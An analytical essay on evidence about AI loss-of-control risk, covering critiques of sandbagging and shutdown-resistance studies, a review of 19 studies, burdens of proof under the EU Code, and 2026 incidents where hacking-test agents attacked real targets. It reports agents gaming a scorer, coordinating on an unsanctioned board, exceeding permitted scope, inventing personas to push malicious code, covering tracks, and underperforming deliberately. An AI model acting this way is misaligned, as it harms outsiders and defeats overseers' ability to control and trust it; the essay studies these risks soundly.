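Another fault is the lack of proper comparisons. In one study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The result could show only that models follow instructions.

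Some studies tell a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to let itself be shut down, and then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a way to test whether this result seems alarming only because the scenario is frightening. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as often as it resists shutdown, it may only be handling conflicting instructions badly. This experiment would be useful, but a system that ignored one shutdown command in ten would be a problem for its owners even if it also ignored one dessert instruction in ten.

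They also object to saying that models "understand that they are scheming" or "pretend". They argue that a model can play many characters, and that we can't infer an actor's own desires from a performance as a gangster.

Defenders of these experiments can accept much of this. A researcher needs comparisons to say how often models blackmail people. But a *red team*, which attacks a system to find failures, needs only one example to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules. The blackmail scenario was a stress test of this kind.

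The comparison with actors is less convincing. Customers mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so they need to know what that character tends to do. And unlike an actor firing blanks, an agent playing a blackmailer can do real harm, because it sends the threat if it has a working email account.

The criticism therefore succeeds against anyone who treats a rate from a staged scenario as a forecast. It doesn't show that the behaviour is unlikely, and Summerfield and colleagues don't claim it does. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

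### Nineteen studies

A broader review by Uuk and colleagues, from October 2026, covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the team independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to, covered all of that property, and would carry over to real use. They then combined these judgements into a verdict on each property.

Six properties were rated "weakly plausible": agency, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but leads to bad results elsewhere). Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because one study supported it and another counted against it. Situational awareness, which includes recognising tests, was rated "weakly implausible". This verdict is somewhat reassuring about test recognition, but it is the least stable, since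 more generous scoring would change it to "weakly plausible".

"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence and doesn't mean that the risk is small. No study did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, yet even these studies gave only weak support.

The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about those of late 2026. It also concentrates on capabilities. Uuk and colleagues wanted to know what near-future models could do, regardless of any guardrails developers add, and they found that research on propensities was still sparse.

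Their list also includes self-preservation, which they define as a model's attempts to resist shutdown. This is a propensity in the sense used here, rather than a capability. They acknowledge in a footnote that capabilities and propensities can be hard to separate.

More research on propensities may not fill the gap completely. Uuk and colleagues point out that for the most dangerous properties, a fully realistic test may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, researchers could not responsibly give a model a real chance to take over a power grid to see how it would behave.

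### Two burdens of proof

Anyone who predicts a takeover has to support the propensity premise. It isn't enough to point out that 1,000 clean runs are consistent with a rate of 0.3%, because they are also consistent with a rate of zero. A sceptic who says only that the case is unproven needs no further evidence, but one who says that the risk is negligible does, and 1,000 clean runs don't provide it.

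A regulator has to decide what to allow before anyone has settled the argument. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent, but aviation authorities don't presume that a new aircraft is safe, because wrongly convicting someone and wrongly approving an aircraft have different consequences. So 1,000 clean runs can fail to support a prediction of takeover and still be too few to justify giving a model control of a power grid.

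While models were weak, their developers could easily answer such worries by arguing that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even if it tried. This is an *argument from inability*, and it makes evidence about the model's propensities unnecessary. Once a model is capable of the harm, its developers need evidence that it wouldn't do it.

Once tests show that a model can hack into computers or evade monitoring, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. The developer has to show instead that the model won't misuse the ability, that it lacks the access to do so, or that people would notice and stop it in time. Only the first of these arguments is directly about propensity, and a developer could combine all three.

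Even an argument from inability depends partly on propensity, because a capability test works only if the model is trying. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learnt that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It did worse than it otherwise would have, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The experimenters built in the incentive, so we can infer little from the result about how often models underperform on purpose when unprompted. But a developer who infers inability from a low score has to rule out deliberate underperformance.

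### The European Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has an appendix that separately lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities that could be sources of serious risk. The code describes one way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models.

| Capabilities include | Propensities include |
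|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Misalignment with human intent |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | A tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways |
| Long-term planning and strategy | Harmful resistance to goal modification, or power-seeking |
| Evading human oversight | Colluding with other AI systems |
| Replicating or improving itself | Lawlessness, or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties |

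A third list covers matters such as the model's access to tools and the amount of human oversight, which correspond roughly to opportunity.

Loss of control is one of four risks that a company must always assess. Before it puts a model on the market, it has to analyse these risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections and assess the model again. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the company has to set acceptable levels of risk in advance and document that it stays below them. So the company has to make the case that its model is safe, without regulators first having to prove that it is dangerous.

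The Code still leaves room for a version of the argument from inability. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on the relevant tests and the company knows of no difference in its propensities that would materially increase the risk. A less capable model with worse propensities would therefore not automatically qualify.

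The Code's requirement that companies use the best available elicitation fits capabilities better than propensities. It defines elicitation as work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities *or propensities* to measure their full range. Testers want to know the maximum of a capability, but the maximum of a propensity may only show what a model does when someone orders it to misbehave, as in the *SysAdmin* check that produced power-seeking in every run. The requirement that tests also match the model's expected use is more helpful, because the rate of a behavior means little without the circumstances in which it was measured.

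The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by recalling a model.

Companies also write their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared several of them with the Code, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy as version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026 and relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. So a company that places the burden of proof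 on itself can later change what happens if it fails to meet that burden.

### Should developers carry the burden?

The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. They know how they trained a model, can test versions without safeguards, and see records of how customers use it. An outsider who had to prove that the model was dangerous would need the developer's cooperation. Developers also profit from releasing the model, while other people bear much of the risk. If ignorance counted in developers' favour, they would have little reason to look for evidence of danger.

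Uuk and colleagues add that weak evidence of an irreversible harm is a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss the harm. The Code similarly appeals to the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

One objection to putting the burden of proof on developers is that they may be unable to meet it. If a regulator demanded 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about 3 million independent, realistic test runs with no misbehavior. Testing the worst cases realistically may be impossible. A strict rule could therefore ban a harmless model because nobody can prove that it is harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that it is difficult to say when a model would be likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory protections.

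A looser version has the opposite problem, because a company that designs, runs and interprets its own tests can usually find some that its model passes. The Code calls for rigorous and reproducible tests, which helps, but the company still has an interest in the result.

Meeting the burden also takes time and money that could go toward harms with better evidence behind them. Uuk and colleagues favour more testing but still warn regulators against diverting resources from such harms. The cost to small companies is probably the lesser concern in Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. But rules that cover so few companies in one market can do little about a competitor elsewhere that skips the tests.

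These objections count mostly against demanding proof that a model would never seek power, and much less against requiring a developer to let outsiders run varied tests, to limit the model's access to situations like the ones tested, and to monitor what happens afterwards. People monitoring the model might still not notice the most serious failures in time to reverse them. Even 100,000 realistic runs without a bad event would be consistent with about 30 bad events in a million uses, so the model's access should depend on how much damage one such event could do.

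## What do the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, several cybersecurity tests accidentally gave AI agents real opportunities to do harm, of a kind no researcher could responsibly set up on purpose. Agents that were supposed to attack practice targets went after outsiders, and they left long records of what they did and wrote. These tests usefully complement the laboratory studies of propensity because nobody had designed them to tempt a model into misbehaving.

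### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". ExploitGym's developers estimate that the task is unintentionally impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and that was running with reduced safeguards.

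In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from records they examined over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

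Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions, as an early account in The Decoder had described. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they expected that the scorer would also check the record of each agent's work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days on projects meant to deceive the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of them.

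These agents had a fairly stable aim for as long as they ran. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer organised hundreds of others. Experiments failed and some agents crashed, but the rest kept returning to the problem of the scorer. This looks very different from the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured. However, the number of agents involved makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the agents read one another's messages. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part, but an agent that joins because hundreds of others are joining is not an independent case.

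The agents' aim also differed slightly from the one OpenAI had given them. OpenAI had told them to use only the specified weakness, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it, so LeCun's remark that rogue agents do exactly what people asked doesn't fit this case. The agents pursued a pass mark instead of doing the exercise as intended, much as Karnofsky would expect of systems that learn from imperfect judges. However, a hidden attachment to good marks may not be needed to explain this, since OpenAI had warned them in the instructions that other approaches would fail.

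### What they did with the access

Along the way, the agents gained computing resources, internet access, other people's credentials and administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. Instrumental convergence predicts this, since each of these helped the agents deal with the scorer.

There is little sign that the agents valued such things for their own sake. The newcomer that organised much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own target program. When other agents looked and found no connection, it seems to have lost interest, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had reason to keep its access to a compromised company even if that didn't help with a test. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, some of those still running noted that their access had stopped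 working, then waited or told the others.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing in order to learn something useful for the rest, which doesn't fit the picture of agents that each wanted only to pass. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic. Other agents looked for candidates with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments dropped it shortly before finishing, because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Another recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and didn't take part.

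Helping one another was not part of the agents' tasks, so it is the best candidate in the case for an aim that nobody assigned. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learnt in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain the behaviour. If so, developers had taught the habit for good reasons, and it carried over to a situation where they did not want it. Most agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

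Some of this behaviour seems to have outlasted the task. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that earlier agents had used for their board, which erased their messages. Two days later the main board appeared, built by new agents that could not read those messages. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to more than two months before the attack and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a brief second-hand summary, says OpenAI's technical report found that training had inadvertently taught the models to cheat and to communicate.

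So something persisted without shared notes, presumably in the models' weights, but it looks more like a tendency to cheat and seek help when stuck than a plan. It appeared in tasks that gave the agents a reason to cheat, so it is weak evidence of persistent agency. Such a tendency can still do a lot of harm if every copy starts with it and the copies find a way to pool what they learn.

The test conditions explain much of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some of them budgets for days of work, and unknowingly gave many of them impossible tasks. It had also switched off some protections, and it argues in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. But these conditions don't explain why so many agents continued after recognising that they were breaking the rules. A person given an impossible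 exam question might be tempted to cheat, but most people would not go as far as breaking into a company.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had. They also say it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Their account of the sequence of events is therefore more reliable than their account of the agents' motives.

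### Forty-three runs of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
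|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. It proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

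These shares are rough estimates. Even if the runs were independent, no incidents in 44 runs would be consistent with a rate of almost 7%. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how others working on the same challenge could reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The effort therefore outlasted the agent that began it, although the aim was still the flag that AISI had asked for.

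Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs. But a single agent took most of the 19 unsanctioned actions in one sustained effort, and the maintainer was no safer for the other runs having gone well.

AISI concluded that the agent acted this way to complete its task. Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The instructions contributed to it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without leaving the permitted area. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet. The mistake can't fully explain the conduct, because in other runs the agent left the permitted area even though it had everything it needed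 to succeed as intended.

Anthropic had already found similar incidents in its own tests. In September, it published an assessment of four cases in which its models gained access to outside systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. One case shows how an agent can seek resources without valuing them for their own sake. Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious software package. It needed an account to do so, and the account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When it found a free email provider, it no longer needed the money and continued the attack.

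Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases, and no attempts to evade oversight or work with other agents. By contrast, the agent in AISI's exercise covered its tracks and left help for other agents.

### "It is only a simulation"

These agents might have attacked real people because they thought the people were part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic said roughly this about its first three cases. After a closer look, it withdrew the claim and said it should not have inferred what a model believed from what the model said it believed.

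Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic reran the model from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and also describes the model as reckless.

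AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. They report that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when AISI edited the summary of the model's progress to say the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

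Mythos 5's mistakes also all went in one direction. It wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never gave a bad argument that its targets were real. This alone doesn't prove that it was looking for an excuse, because a model trained mostly in artificial environments might reasonably assume that the next one is artificial too. The attacks that followed an admission of harm are harder to explain by that assumption.

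This is some of the best evidence so far against the doubt about coherent goals, at least within a single task. If the goal of finishing a task can distort what a model concludes about its surroundings, the model is doing more than following a series of habits prompted by the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) supports this with replays of the original run. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Few runs may ever reach such a point, but once this one had, the attack was likely.

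In some models, other considerations sometimes outweighed the task. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its surroundings as real, although it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, but did so much less often in reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Newer models have also done better. In a simulation of Mythos 5's attack from the earlier Anthropic case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models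 behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. If the reason is test awareness, the improvement could disappear in real use.

### Astra and Sol

In September, AISI said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

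To complete an attack, a model has to try it and succeed, so its completion rate is the share of runs in which it tries multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, but that doesn't show that Astra is more than four times as inclined to attack. If, to use invented figures, Astra tries in 36.5% of runs and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, at least three different combinations of attempt rate and success rate for Sol would produce the reported result.

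| Model | Tries | Succeeds when it tries | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 36.5% | 80% | 29.2% |
| Sol, if it is equally inclined but less able | 36.5% | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| Sol, if it is equally able but less inclined | 7.9% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Sol, if it is more inclined but much less able | 63% | 10% | 6.3% |

Astra is certainly more able. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. The last row would fit OpenAI's claim that its own evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, though it may look perverse. The two sets of tests may also have covered different situations.

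Counting attempts would help but would not fully separate the two quantities, because a model can only try a route it has identified. Skill can also reduce the number of attempts, since a model that can solve an exercise properly has less need to cheat. A fairer comparison would give both models the same ready-made opportunity to attack, along with a legitimate route that is equally hard for each. Even then, the result would only describe their behaviour in a simulation, which they might recognise as one.

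Whether completed attacks have risen because of the models' ability or their inclinations hardly matters to the people they might attack, who face the same rate either way, but it does matter for predicting what the next model will do. If ability alone explains the rise, future models will complete more attacks as they improve, even if their inclinations stay the same, unless developers reduce how often the models try.

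Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This doesn't show whether the model had an aim of its own, since an agent can exceed its authority because it misread its instructions or because it put the result ahead of permission. AISI (2026) counts both as failures of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

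The decision is also evidence about whether developers will correct their systems. Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters whether a developer would ever try to disable one of its own expensive systems after that system sought power. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and barred its own researchers from using it. It is debatable whether this meets the terms of the forecasting question, but the company did give up the use of one model and the planned release of another. It did so when its agents' misconduct was in the news and the agents had no lasting control over anything.

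### Two readings

A defender of the risk argument can point out that these agents deceived people, evaded oversight, gathered resources and, in OpenAI's case, worked together in the hundreds. They needed only strong abilities, an assigned task and too little regard for anyone in the way. Zador and LeCun may well be right that machines have no urge to dominate, but that did not protect Hugging Face or the maintainer. On this reading, the incidents are small-scale versions of Russell's coffee robot example, except that developers were trying to prevent them.

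A sceptic can reply that none of these actions shows an open-ended pursuit of power. The agents were trying to get flags and pass marks. They acquired what seemed useful for that, sometimes gave up on routes that led nowhere, and in no documented case tried to control anything beyond that. Hacking exercises also direct a model to attack something, so an agent that attacks the wrong target departs less from its task than one that is asked to book dental appointments and commits a crime. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no case as severe as the four it had already identified.

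Both readings are accurate, and they are compatible. The search of transcripts is less reassuring than its size suggests, because most of those runs probably gave the model no route to the outside world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concedes that the absence of observed failures in its own tests does not establish reliability across settings. The defender also has to explain why an agent with a larger job would go as far as disempowering humanity, which is much more extreme than stealing credentials for a test.

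Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed a phone number, and stopped when it didn't need one. If agents generally seek as much power as the next obstacle requires, the amount will depend on the tasks people give them and on whether those tasks have an end. The agents of July 2026 had a flag to find and at most a few days to find it, so their behaviour doesn't show what agents would do on longer, more open-ended tasks. To test this, researchers could give an agent a legitimate task lasting weeks, in which more access would always help a little, and see whether it ever stops acquiring more.
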